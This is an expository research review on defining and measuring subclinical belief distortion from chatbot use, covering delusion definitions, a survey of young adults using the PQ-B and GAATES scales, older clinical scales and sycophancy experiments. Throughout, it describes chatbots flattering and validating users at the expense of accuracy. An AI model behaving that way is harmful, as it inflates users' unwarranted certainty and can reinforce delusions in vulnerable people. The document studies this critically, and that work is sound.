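# Defining and measuring belief distortion short of psychosis caused by conversational AI

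## What counts as a distorted belief short of psychosis

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are programs that answer users in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which are statistical systems that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Since 2021 journalists, and more recently psychiatrists, have described people who developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. These cases raise the wider question of whether talking to a chatbot can also leave an otherwise well person more certain of something than the evidence justifies, or slower to notice and correct a mistake.

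Belief distortion is a gap between a person's confidence in a belief and the confidence that the evidence available to them warrants. It is subclinical when it falls short of the symptoms, distress or impairment that would justify a psychiatric diagnosis. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) describe how patients and other users gradually become more convinced of ideas they rehearse with a chatbot and give those ideas more attention, often with a feeling of insight or revelation. They add that the experience need not be pathological and that some people come away from it with renewed curiosity.

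They think these milder shifts are more common than outright delusions, but nobody has counted them. The closest available figure covers only severe cases. According to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, about 7 in every 10,000 people who use the chatbot each week show signs that they may be having a psychotic or manic emergency. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) points out that this is about half a million of the 800 million weekly users.

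### Delusions and their neighbours

Psychiatrists recognise psychosis by a group of symptoms, chiefly delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech, often with a major decline in functioning, according to the summary of the current American manual in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025). Delusion is the relevant symptom here. The manual's fifth edition, the DSM-5, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". Under the older, stricter definition still in its glossary, the belief must be false, rest on a wrong inference about external reality, and persist despite both obvious proof to the contrary and the disagreement of almost everyone else. It must also not be one that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as an article of religious faith.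 Much of this goes back to the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, who in 1913 gave three working marks of a delusion: subjective certainty, resistance to correction, and false or impossible content.

All three marks fail in some cases. A man with a delusion of jealousy may be right that his wife is unfaithful, but his belief is still a delusion because of how he formed it and how he holds on to it. Some delusions cannot be disproved in practice, so the person has no proof to resist, and some philosophers argue that people with delusions can respond to evidence. The entry on delusion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science collects these objections. Certainty can also fail as a mark, because conviction in a delusion can fluctuate and people do not always act in line with it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009).

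The marks also fit too many beliefs. Believers in a conspiracy theory may dismiss counterevidence quickly and with complete certainty, and *Soaring seas, forest fires and deadly drought*, a discussion of climate conspiracy theories, describes the dilemma this creates for a psychiatrist who has to classify such a belief. Religious conviction can be just as certain and hard to change. The glossary exempts it because other people share it. Critics find this arbitrary because a belief isn't better supported when more people hold it, and because the exemption rules out group delusions by definition.

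Psychiatrists call some of the beliefs in between overvalued ideas. An overvalued idea makes sense given the person's life and values, but it carries far too much emotional weight and comes to dominate their thought and conduct, without being a delusion or an obsession. *Overvalued Ideas* (Dork, Dimenstein et al., 2026) proposes a similar definition after reviewing more than a century of disagreement. The German psychiatrist Carl Wernicke coined the term in the 1890s, and later writers applied it to conditions such as anorexia nervosa. Specialists still disagree about whether an overvalued idea is shared by others in the person's subculture. Rahman (2018), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, complains that the DSM-5 treats it as an unshared belief of "less than delusional intensity", although Wernicke used the term for shared beliefs. The disagreement has had consequences in court. One team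 of psychiatrists decided that Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, had delusions stemming from schizophrenia. A second team found him legally responsible, and the court concluded that he held extremist beliefs in common with other right-wing groups.

A belief that someone develops with a chatbot over weeks doesn't fit easily on either side of this argument. The chatbot agrees with the user, but Morrin and colleagues observe that its agreement often reflects the user's own views rather than any social consensus. They expect this to make any test that depends on a community's beliefs harder to apply, and suggest that psychiatrists may need to focus less on what a person believes and more on how flexibly the person believes it.

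### Rating the features one by one

Even if no single feature identifies a distorted belief, a clinician can rate several features separately. The psychologist Daniel Freeman, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, describes delusions as unfounded, firmly held, resistant to change, preoccupying, distressing and disruptive of social life. These features can vary independently. Someone who is 95% sure that a colleague is undermining them may think about it once a month, while someone who is only half sure may lie awake over it every night. Some clinical scales rate conviction by itself, and a study of subclinical change needs to do at least that, because conviction may well change before distress or conduct does. Distress or conduct can also change first. Morrin and colleagues know of cases in which compulsive use of the chatbot did more damage than any belief that came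 out of it.

Features that vary by degree suggest a continuum from the odd beliefs that many healthy people hold to the delusions of a person who is ill. Surveys partly support this, with abundant evidence that delusion-like experiences are widespread in the general population. Morrin and colleagues place the effects of chatbots on one spectrum, from slow drift to fully formed conviction. The philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026) disagree in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*. They argue that psychosis is a qualitatively different state, an estrangement from the shared world, and not an accumulation of milder symptoms, though they accept that delusional conviction sometimes builds gradually.

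Researchers can measure subclinical distortion without settling this dispute, because a rise in unwarranted conviction is worth knowing about whether or not it is a step towards illness. But while the dispute remains open, a rise of a few points on a scale can't be taken as a step towards psychosis. Surveys of healthy people also have a practical problem, which is that people who click through a questionnaire without reading it can appear both deluded and hasty. Several studies had linked delusion-like beliefs with "jumping to conclusions", the habit of deciding on very little evidence, but when Sulik and colleagues (2023) removed careless respondents from the data, the link shrank greatly or disappeared.

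### Four things a study might call distortion

Researchers use "distortion" and its near-synonyms for at least four different changes in a person.

The simplest candidate is a false belief, which researchers can detect using only questions with known answers. But a false belief is not necessarily distorted in the sense defined above. For example, a user who accepts one plausible error from a chatbot that has been right all week believes something false on good grounds.

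Excess confidence is a separate problem, and a person can be too sure even of a true belief. To measure it, researchers must ask how sure the person is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare the answer with the confidence that the evidence supports or, over many questions, with the share of answers that turn out to be right. Calibration scores use the second comparison.

Another kind of distortion is weakened self-correction, in which a person becomes less likely to look for evidence against a belief, or to lower their confidence or drop the belief when they find it. A single confidence rating cannot detect this. Two people may both report 80% confidence, and the difference between them appears only when a researcher shows them the same contrary fact and only one becomes less confident.

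Last, a person may change their mind about which sources deserve trust. This is usually called epistemic drift, though authors also use the term more broadly. Morrin and colleagues use it for gradual, cumulative shifts in what feels true or plausible. In an earlier paper, which Nielsen and Osler quote, they wrote of a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots as mental health support, applies the term to a slow reorganisation of how users judge truth and know themselves. Nielsen and Osler describe it concretely enough to measure, as a user trusting the chatbot over outside sources, finding the beliefs built with it more reliable than the consensus, or coming to regard mainstream knowledge as irrelevant. A study could test for the first of these by attributing the same claim to a chatbot,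 a doctor and a newspaper and recording how much each version changes the person's belief in the claim.

What people say about their trust may not match what they do. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) therefore separates cognitive drift, a change in beliefs, confidence thresholds and frames of interpretation, from behavioural drift, which includes checking an AI system's output less often. Nielsen and Osler would say that all these measures miss "existential drift", their term for a change in a person's whole sense of what is real and ordinary. They would not expect percentage ratings of individual propositions to detect such a change. They may be right, but they do not yet offer a way to tell whether it has happened.

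### A worked example

Suppose a woman thinks it 30% likely that a food supplement is giving her headaches. She stops taking it and the headaches ease, which, let us say, is twice as likely to happen if the supplement was to blame as if it was not. Statisticians call that figure of two the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, says to multiply the odds by it:

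- Odds before: 30 to 70.
- Odds after: 30 × 2 to 70, or 60 to 70.
- Probability after: 60 ÷ 130, or about 46%.

She discusses it with a chatbot, learns nothing new, and afterwards says she is 80% sure. Her confidence is 34 percentage points higher than the evidence supports.

Whether the supplement caused the headaches has little bearing on whether her belief is distorted. If 46% is the warranted figure, the supplement is to blame in 46 of every 100 such cases, and in those cases her 80% is closer to the truth than 46% is. A study that only checked her answer against the facts would therefore sometimes score the chat as an improvement.

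It is also impossible to tell from the 80% alone how she got there. One possible cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If the chatbot approvingly restates her one piece of evidence in three different ways, and she counts each restatement as new support, she multiplies her odds by 2 × 2 × 2 and arrives at 77%. Another possible cause is misplaced trust. Morrin and colleagues treat a chatbot's output as testimony, which the user weighs by how reliable it seems. If the only evidence were instead the chatbot's own verdict, and the chatbot were right on such yes-or-no questions two times in three, the verdict would have a likelihood ratio of two (⅔ ÷ ⅓), and she should again end at 46%. If she believed it was right nine times in ten, she would use a ratio of nine and reach 79%. Her arithmetic would be correct, but her confidence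 would be far too high because she had misjudged the chatbot's reliability, so warning her against counting evidence twice would not help.

Measuring self-correction also requires a second rating, taken after she sees contrary evidence. Suppose she learns something that is four times as likely if the supplement is not at fault as if it is. Her confidence that it is at fault should fall from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 50% (even odds). If it falls only to 78%, she has a problem with self-correction that her first rating did not show.

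The likelihood ratio is rarely known outside made-up cases. The chat may also contain real evidence, which raises the warranted confidence and shrinks the excess. For these reasons, experimenters like puzzles and quizzes, where they control what counts as evidence, and a strong opinion about politics or a marriage is much harder to call distorted.

### What the chatbot caused

The 34 points measure how far the woman's confidence exceeds what her evidence supports. To show that the chatbot caused them, we would also have to compare what she believes now with what she would have believed without it, because people overrate their hunches on their own too. If she would have reached 65% by herself, the chatbot added 15 points, and she would have had the other 19 anyway. If she would have reached 90%, the chatbot lowered her confidence by 10 points, though she is still 34 points too sure.

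Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the same conversation, but random assignment allows the comparison to be made between groups. Researchers randomly assign some participants to talk to the chatbot and others to do the task without one, as a no-chat control. Before the task starts, the two groups are alike on average in temperament, prior opinion, mental health and other traits, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The difference between their average confidence afterwards estimates the average effect of the chat. It does not give the effect on any one person, and it can hide large effects on a few people. If one participant in twenty rises by 40 points and the others do not change, the average rises by only two. The choice of control group also determines which effect is measured. Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a blunt one shows the effect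 of agreeableness, not the effect of talking to a chatbot.

Even detailed case histories cannot provide this comparison. Morrin and colleagues note that heavier use often seems to come before a rise in conviction, but also that someone already forming a delusion may turn to the chatbot for reassurance, in which case the illness causes the use. Changes in symptoms when a person stops and restarts use are at best suggestive evidence that the chatbot is the cause. In the first published clinical case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, which Augustin and colleagues summarise, the patient relapsed after returning to it but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication.

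### Drift in people with no psychiatric history

Most of the clinical writing concerns vulnerable people, but in *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose a feedback loop that could affect users more generally. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and because raters like agreement, the chatbots learn to validate users. Users also favour whatever fits what they already think. Each reply strengthens the user's belief, and the user expresses that stronger belief in the next message, which the chatbot validates again. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest harm among people with mental health difficulties, but think the same loop is likely to affect the general population "in more subtle ways".

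Dohnány and colleagues' own evidence comes from 300 simulated conversations with no human participants. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user, with varying degrees of paranoia, whose team had not invited them to lunch. A second copy played the chatbot, under instructions that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions, and a third rated the paranoia in each message. Paranoia on either side predicted more of it in the other side's next message. This shows that a language model takes on the tone of what it reads, but it doesn't show whether people do the same, which is the question here. The researchers say that much of their proposal is speculative and that they do not know how common the loop is.

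Nielsen and Osler reason that if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people, then with so many users there should be far more clinical cases. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, likewise interpret the evidence so far as showing that chatbots reinforce delusional beliefs, not that they create schizophrenia from nothing. Nielsen and Osler's argument has some force against the claim about psychosis but almost none against subtle drift, since a person who is 20 points too sure of a business plan never comes to a clinic. A better reason to doubt such drift is that, in randomised trials, conversations of several turns with a language model have durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Whether a chatbot distorts or corrects beliefs may depend on how it behaves and on what the user takes it to be. Dohnány and colleagues suspect that in the wider population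 chatbots will sway people less through companionship than by seeming impartial and well informed. If they are right, a study that recruits only lonely or emotionally attached users will look for the drift in the wrong people.

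## Psychiatric questionnaires: a survey of young American adults

Researchers can look for such drift by giving a psychiatric questionnaire to people who are not patients. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 without selecting them for loneliness, illness or heavy chatbot use. In July 2025 they recruited 1,003 people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They dropped 44 who failed at least one of two attention checks and 7 who left too much of the main questionnaire blank. Of the 952 who remained, 846 had used a generative AI system such as ChatGPT.

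The researchers compared people with high and low scores on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. High scorers were no more likely ever to have used AI, but those who had used it did so more often. Of these, 22.0% used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of low scorers. Almost half (46.5%) regarded an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22.0% of low scorers. The abstract also lists long sessions among the differences, but the results don't support this. Sessions typically lasted more than half an hour for 13.3% of high scorers and 10.4% of low scorers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

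### What a score of 20 means

The screening questionnaire is the PQ-B, which clinics use to find young people with the early, milder symptoms that can precede a psychotic illness. *The Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B)* (Loewy and Cannon, 2010) sets out its 21 yes-or-no questions about the past month. Some concern plainly strange experiences, such as sensing an invisible person or force nearby, while others concern rambling, ringing in the ears or mistrust of other people. For every yes, the person rates from 1 to 5 how far they agree that the experience frightens or concerns them or causes problems. The distress score is the sum of these ratings, from 0 to 105.

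Buck and Maheux counted a distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk, a provisional cutoff from earlier research. A person can reach it by reporting maximum distress on four items: rambling, being hard for others to understand, feeling suspicious of people, and worrying that something may be wrong with their mind. None of these is a false belief, and a very anxious student might report all four. Someone who is delighted because a chatbot has persuaded them that they are a genius may score only one point on the question about being unusually gifted. The same belief would add five points if it frightened them badly. Pleasant convictions therefore add the least to the score, although a feeling of insight or revelation is typical of the drift that Morrin and colleagues describe.

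Of the 952 people, 267 (28%) scored 20 or more. Far fewer are likely to be at clinical high risk, which a clinician has to establish by interview. *The Mini-SIPS*, a paper on a short form of one such interview, cites a meta-analysis that found a 1.7% rate of clinical high risk among young people in the general population. At that rate, about 16 of the 952 would qualify. Even if the PQ-B identified all of them, about 250 of the 267 would be false positives.

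Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Screening of the college students at clinical high risk for psychosis*, followed up high scorers in a much larger sample. Of 23,063 Chinese students, 10,330 (44.8%) reached the cutoff distress score of 24. After telephone and face-to-face interviews, the researchers confirmed clinical high risk in 72. They probably missed some cases, because several hundred students did not answer the phone or declined an interview, but the gap between 10,330 and 72 is still very large. Students without the diagnosis averaged 24.6, just above the cutoff. The American AI users averaged 13.9, so a score that is ordinary in one population can be unusual in another.

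Even among patients, a score of 20 or more gives a clinician little information. Savill, Loewy and colleagues (2024), in *The diagnostic accuracy of screening for psychosis spectrum disorders*, interviewed 145 young adults who had sought mental health help at primary care clinics. Of these, 45.5% had a psychosis spectrum disorder, which covers both full psychosis and clinical high risk. Among those who scored 20 or more, 51.0% had one. The likelihood ratio of a positive result was 1.25, barely better than no test. A stricter cutoff of 27 still produced 34 false positives, of whom 31 reported low mood and 30 reported anxiety.

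That last finding matters for the survey because someone who is anxious or low may score high on the PQ-B and also turn to a chatbot for comfort. Of the motives for using AI, emotional support correlated most strongly with PQ-B scores (0.33). *Addressing the elephant in the screening room* makes the related point that questions many healthy people answer yes to may capture normal experience more than risk. Loewy and Cannon warn that the PQ-B does not diagnose anything, and Buck and Maheux repeat the warning. Their 28% is best read as the share of people whom a screening programme would invite for an interview. False alarms can do harm, but the difficulty here is that researchers studying chatbots could mistake ordinary unhappiness for a change in belief.

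### Sixteen statements about AI

The PQ-B has no questions about chatbots, so Buck and Maheux wrote a second questionnaire, the Generative AI Aberrant Thoughts and Experiences Scale (GAATES). They based its 16 statements about AI on the most common themes of delusions in a recent meta-analysis. Some statements describe possible delusions about AI, such as that it is trying to control the person, and others describe uses of AI that might sustain an existing delusion. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), so totals range from 16 to 80.

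People who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest. In a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain why answers are correlated, Buck and Maheux found a single factor that accounted for 53% of the variance. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.95, which for 16 items corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.54 between pairs of items. Neither figure shows why people answer consistently, since a scale that measured general suspicion, or a general willingness to agree, could produce the same numbers.

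The average total was 36.2 in the elevated-risk group and 26.4 in the low-risk group. Across the 16 statements, that is an average of 2.3 and 1.6 per statement, where 2 means "disagree". The average person in the elevated-risk group therefore leaned towards rejecting the statements, and part of the difference in totals may reflect how strongly people disagreed. The share of people who agreed with each statement is more informative. The table below shortens the statements and ranks them by odds ratio, which is the odds of agreeing in the elevated-risk group divided by the odds in the low-risk group. The right-hand column is conjecture, since nobody asked the respondents what they meant.

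| Statement, shortened | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio | An ordinary reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives me facts about people working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.32 | Asked about a stalker or a scam |
| I found hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% | 5.76 | Learned something obscure |
| Others use AI to harm me | 13.7% | 2.8% | 5.49 | Someone made a fake image of them |
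| AI showed me how others try to control my actions | 25.3% | 6.1% | 5.20 | Asked about a controlling partner |
| AI helps me learn how people spy on me | 13.3% | 3.3% | 4.48 | Asked how companies track phones |
| AI helps me decode secret messages meant for me | 24.1% | 6.9% | 4.25 | None obvious |
| AI treats me specially because of who I am | 25.7% | 7.6% | 4.21 | The chatbot stores notes about its user |
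| AI tells me things only I can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% | 4.12 | The chatbot refers to earlier private chats |
| AI can reveal that I am special, unique or powerful | 28.2% | 8.8% | 4.09 | Everyone is unique |
| AI gave me information on the world's true nature that mainstream sources lack | 23.2% | 7.1% | 3.96 | Read about little-known research |
| AI tries to control my behaviour | 13.7% | 4.1% | 3.68 | Thinks the app encourages overuse |
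| AI helps me see that others read or manipulate my thoughts | 23.7% | 8.4% | 3.37 | Asked about a manipulative friend |
| Someone uses AI to monitor me in particular | 13.7% | 4.6% | 3.27 | An employer tracks its staff |
| AI systems use people's data to influence world events | 27.0% | 10.6% | 3.12 | Algorithms select political posts |
| AI tries to read or manipulate my thoughts | 15.8% | 6.0% | 2.96 | Finds the chatbot flattering |
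| AI is a bid by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% | 2.57 | Holds a political view of AI companies |

The statement at the top, "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me", describes persecution, and few people in ordinary circumstances would accept it. But a well-informed person might agree that "AI systems use data from their users to influence world events", because companies do use personal data to decide which political posts and advertisements people see. A critic of the AI industry might likewise accept that AI is a bid for control by the powerful, the statement that drew the most agreement in both groups.

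Even the statements about surveillance are ambiguous. According to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, recommendation algorithms now personalise so precisely that users can't distinguish the experience from targeted monitoring. The statement that AI behaves specially "because of who I am" fairly describes a chatbot that remembers its user's job and tastes.

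The ranking offers some support for the scale. Three of the four statements with the highest odds ratios concern harm or control by others, while the two that read most like political opinions are near the bottom. However, the groups differ slightly more on the ambiguous statement about world events (16.4 percentage points) than on the one about facts on people who mean harm (13.9 points). A total score counts both statements equally. A person who distrusts technology companies can have the same total as one who believes that the news contains coded messages for her.

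GAATES cannot measure belief distortion because none of its statements involves rating how sure the person is or what evidence they have.

### What could produce the correlation

GAATES totals correlated with PQ-B distress scores at 0.40 across all AI users, 0.28 within the elevated-risk group and 0.11 within the low-risk group. Squaring these correlations shows that the two scores share 16%, 8% and 1% of their variation. Part of the drop occurs because splitting people by their PQ-B scores leaves less variation within each group, and scores in the low-risk group can only range from 0 to 19. Still, the low-risk group contains most of the people relevant to a study of subclinical effects, and the two scores are almost unrelated in that group.

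Some of the correlation comes from shared content. The PQ-B has questions about feeling watched and feeling unusually gifted, and GAATES has statements on the same themes with AI added. A man who already thinks his neighbours are watching him may say yes to both even if no chatbot has changed his beliefs. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that the two may overlap somewhat in this way.

Agreement bias is another possible source. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire contains, and they will score high on both the PQ-B and GAATES, because a "yes" or an "agree" raises the score on all 21 PQ-B questions and all 16 GAATES statements. The usual remedy is to reverse the wording of half the statements, so that a person who agrees with everything scores near the middle.

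Careless answering has a similar effect, especially on scales that measure rare experiences. An attentive, healthy person answers "no" to nearly every question, so almost any mistake raises the score. Someone who clicked at random would average 31.5 on the PQ-B, well over the cutoff, and 48 on GAATES, well above the elevated-risk group's average of 36.2.

The averages and spreads that Buck and Maheux report allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If a tenth of the 846 users clicked at random and the two scores were unrelated among everyone else, the correlation would be about 0.17. If instead 25 users answered "yes" and "agree" to every item, each would score 84 on the PQ-B and 64 on GAATES, and those 25 alone would produce a correlation of about 0.34.

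The attention checks presumably removed most people who weren't reading, but they would not remove someone who reads each statement and readily agrees. Two checks in a half-hour survey may also miss people whose attention comes and goes. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Sulik and colleagues found that careless respondents had inflated the link between delusion-like beliefs and hasty decisions.

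The individual statements give mixed evidence on whether careless answering explains the gap between the groups. People clicking at random would agree with every statement about 40% of the time, but agreement in the low-risk group ranged from 2.8% to 14.7% and was highest for the most reasonable claims, so most people were evidently reading. However, agreement in the elevated-risk group was 9 to 19 percentage points higher on every statement, whatever its content. If 22 of the 241 people in that group had agreed with everything, they would account for 9 of those points on each statement, which is half the gap or more in most cases. A real, general proneness to odd ideas would produce much the same pattern. Anyone with the raw data could start to separate the two explanations by counting the people who gave the same answer to all 16 statements and repeating the analysis without them.

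Even if the whole correlation is genuine, it doesn't show that chatbots changed anyone's beliefs, because each person answered the survey only once. As in the case histories, the unusual ideas may have come before the chatbot use, and loneliness or anxiety may have led to both. Neither questionnaire records when an idea began. Buck and Maheux list the same possibilities and say their data don't show either harm or benefit.

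The survey included 106 people who had never used AI. They averaged 13.05 on the PQ-B, against 13.90 for users, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. This is weak evidence against a large average effect of AI use on the symptoms the PQ-B covers. But the non-users chose not to use AI, so they can't serve as a no-chat control.

Repeating the survey on the same people would help to show which change comes first. But the PQ-B is poorly suited to short intervals. It covers the past month, so a person who fills it in again after a week is reporting mostly on the same days.

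### Three older scales

Psychiatrists already have scales that rate conviction, or openness to correction, more directly. The Peters Delusions Inventory covers odd beliefs in people outside clinics as well as in patients. Its short form, the PDI-21, has 21 yes-or-no questions, including whether things in magazines or on television seem "written especially for you". After each yes, the person rates from 1 to 5 how distressing the idea is, how often they think about it and how firmly they believe it. *Conspiracy theory and cognitive style* reports an internal reliability of 0.82 and notes that scores are reasonably stable when people take the test twice.

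These ratings would separate a user who is merely curious about a strange idea from one who is sure of it, which neither the PQ-B nor GAATES can do. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of chat logs, uses the same dimensions to argue that chatbots may turn harmless odd ideas into clinically serious ones by increasing preoccupation and conviction.

The PDI-21 can probably detect changes over weeks. *Reducing Delusional Conviction through a Cognitive-Based Group Training Game*, a randomised trial with psychiatric patients, used it as a measure and cites preliminary studies in which scores changed differently with treatment than without it. Whether it can detect changes over days is more doubtful, because someone who goes from 70% to 80% sure may well tick the same box twice on a five-point scale.

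The scoring method can also mislead in a study of change. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* divides each person's summed ratings by the number of beliefs they endorse, so that the result doesn't depend on how many odd beliefs they have. This is sensible for comparing patients, but if a woman with one belief at conviction 5 acquires a second from a chatbot at conviction 2, her average falls from 5 to 3.5 even though she now holds more odd beliefs. The list of beliefs is also fixed and doesn't include convictions about a food supplement or a business plan.

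The Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale avoids this last problem because it starts from the person's own belief. In a semi-structured interview, a trained interviewer first settles with the person on one dominant belief. The interviewer then rates six features of it from 0 to 4:

- conviction
- what the person thinks others make of the belief
- how the person explains that others disagree
- how fixed the belief is
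- whether the person tries to disprove it
- insight, meaning how far the person recognises that the belief may come from an illness

Total scores range from 0 to 24. *Distinguishing delusional beliefs from overvalued ideas in Anorexia Nervosa* classifies a score of 13 to 17 as an overvalued idea and 18 or more as delusional.

The interviewer would ask the woman who blames a supplement for her headaches how sure she is, why her doctor disagrees, and whether she has tested her belief by stopping and restarting the supplement. Her answers would help assess whether she corrects her beliefs as well as how confident she is in them. The question about insight would not fit her well, since she isn't ill.

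In the anorexia study, two interviewers independently scored a fifth of the interviews and agreed perfectly, but alpha was only 0.67. A modest alpha is unsurprising if conviction and the other features can vary independently, and is a reason to report the six ratings separately. *Assessing belief-related insight in eating disorders*, an Italian validation of the scale, recommends such tools for tracking a patient's response to treatment, so the scale is a reasonable candidate for a trial lasting several weeks. Daily interviews with hundreds of healthy volunteers would be expensive, though, and repeatedly asking people why others disagree might make them reconsider their beliefs.

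The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale uses 15 statements, each rated from 0 to 3, to assess people's attitude to their own judgement rather than any particular belief. *The Italian Validation of the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale* describes two parts: self-reflectiveness (nine statements), which is a willingness to consider other explanations and trust feedback, and self-certainty (six statements), which is overconfidence in one's beliefs and reluctance to revise them. One self-certainty statement is that the person's interpretations of their experiences are definitely right. According to *Metacognition in schizophrenia*, the scale's designers began with a ten-question interview based on clinical observation and research on self-correction, then added five items.

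Of the three, this scale appears to come closest to measuring the self-correction that a chatbot might weaken. In *Cognitive Insight in First-Episode Psychosis*, patients completed it before and after a training programme, after every session, and again six months later. This shows that the scale can be used frequently, but not that it detects small changes in healthy people.

Its reliability is weaker. *Insight in schizophrenia is associated with psychoeducation and social support* reports alphas of 0.67 for self-reflectiveness and 0.70 for self-certainty. It also reports that these were 0.56 and 0.50 in the earlier validation of the Turkish version. Low reliability makes small effects harder to detect. If a chatbot raised self-certainty by 0.30 standard deviations, a scale with a reliability of 0.50 would show a difference of about 0.21 (0.30 × √0.50), and a trial using it would need twice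 as many participants as one using a perfectly reliable scale.

*Measuring cognitive insight in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* finds that healthy people can take the Beck scale, but advises leaving out four statements about psychotic experiences when comparing healthy people with patients. It also finds that self-reflectiveness and self-certainty are independent of each other, so the usual composite score, self-reflectiveness minus self-certainty, can hide changes in both. For example, if a chatbot offers several alternative explanations and then warmly endorses the user's own, both scores might rise by three points and leave the composite unchanged.

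A deeper problem is that people have to report on their own open-mindedness. Someone who has become worse at noticing mistakes may not notice the decline, and may sincerely say they welcome correction. Laboratory tests of self-correction don't depend on this self-knowledge.

No chatbot trial appears to have used the Peters, Brown or Beck scale as an outcome. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", but six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users, so none had human participants. The easiest format to adapt may be the delusions section of the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales, as *Relating latent factors* uses it. Participants sum up the core of their belief in a sentence, then answer six questions about preoccupation, distress, conviction and disruption to their lives, each on a scale from 0 to 4. In a chatbot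 trial, they could write the sentence before they were assigned to a group. They could also rate conviction from 0 to 100 so that smaller changes would show.

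## Political attitudes: extremity and certainty after talking to an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. The researchers decided who talked to which chatbot, which avoids the main weakness of a one-off survey. They measured political opinions and self-ratings, not psychiatric symptoms.

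In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans from Prolific rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of that view. They then had a short conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and gave both ratings again. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the four versions of the chatbot:

- an agreeable version, with instructions to validate the participant's view of gun control
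- a disagreeable version, with instructions to question that view and suggest others
- an unmodified version, with no special instructions
- a control version, which talked about owning cats and dogs

The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, a newer model (GPT-5) and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. It left out the unmodified version and split the agreeable and disagreeable versions into ones that supplied facts and ones that did not.

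The control group also talked to a chatbot, but their chat was about pets and probably didn't change their opinions of gun control. A bigger limitation is that only the other groups spent several minutes thinking about a political issue, and that thinking may account for some of the change.

### Scoring a change of attitude

Persuasion researchers usually measure attitude change by asking the same questions before and after a message and subtracting the first score from the second. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), for example, participants rated a policy on three sliders from 0 to 100, talked to a persuasive chatbot, and rated the policy again. The average rose nearly 11 points, from 50.06 to 60.73.

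Subtraction works when the chatbot argues for the same side with everyone. An agreeable chatbot takes each person's side, supporting gun control with its supporters and opposing it with its opponents, so the changes in attitude can cancel out in the average. Researchers therefore also measure attitude extremity, the distance between a person's position and the midpoint of the scale. The table shows four imaginary people on a scale from 0 to 100, with a midpoint of 50.

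| Person | Before | After | Change | Extremity before | Extremity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | −8 | 30 | 38 |
| B | 45 | 35 | −10 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 66 | +6 | 10 | 16 |
| D | 75 | 87 | +12 | 25 | 37 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 | 17.5 | 26.5 |

The group's average position stays at 50, but average extremity rises by 9 points because everyone moves away from the middle.

Measuring extremity can also miss a change of side. Someone who moves from 40 to 60 on a scale with a midpoint of 50 gets the same extremity score both times, because both answers are 10 points from the midpoint. Counting the people who change their minds would capture this shift but not its size. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) used such a count with 83 people and found that 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared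 with 33% after one that reinforced their view and 31% after a balanced one.

Certainty needs its own rating because it can change independently of position. A person at the midpoint of the attitude scale may be completely sure that a compromise is best, and another may move from 80 to 90 without feeling any surer.

### Agreeable and unmodified chatbots

According to figures quoted in Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), the agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and the disagreeable one lowered it by 2.28, relative to the control. Certainty rose by 4.04 points after the agreeable chat and fell after the disagreeable one. These changes are small, but each came from one short conversation.

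Without the control group, the study would have shown a 4.96-point gap in extremity, but not that nearly half of it came from the disagreeable chatbot moderating people's views.

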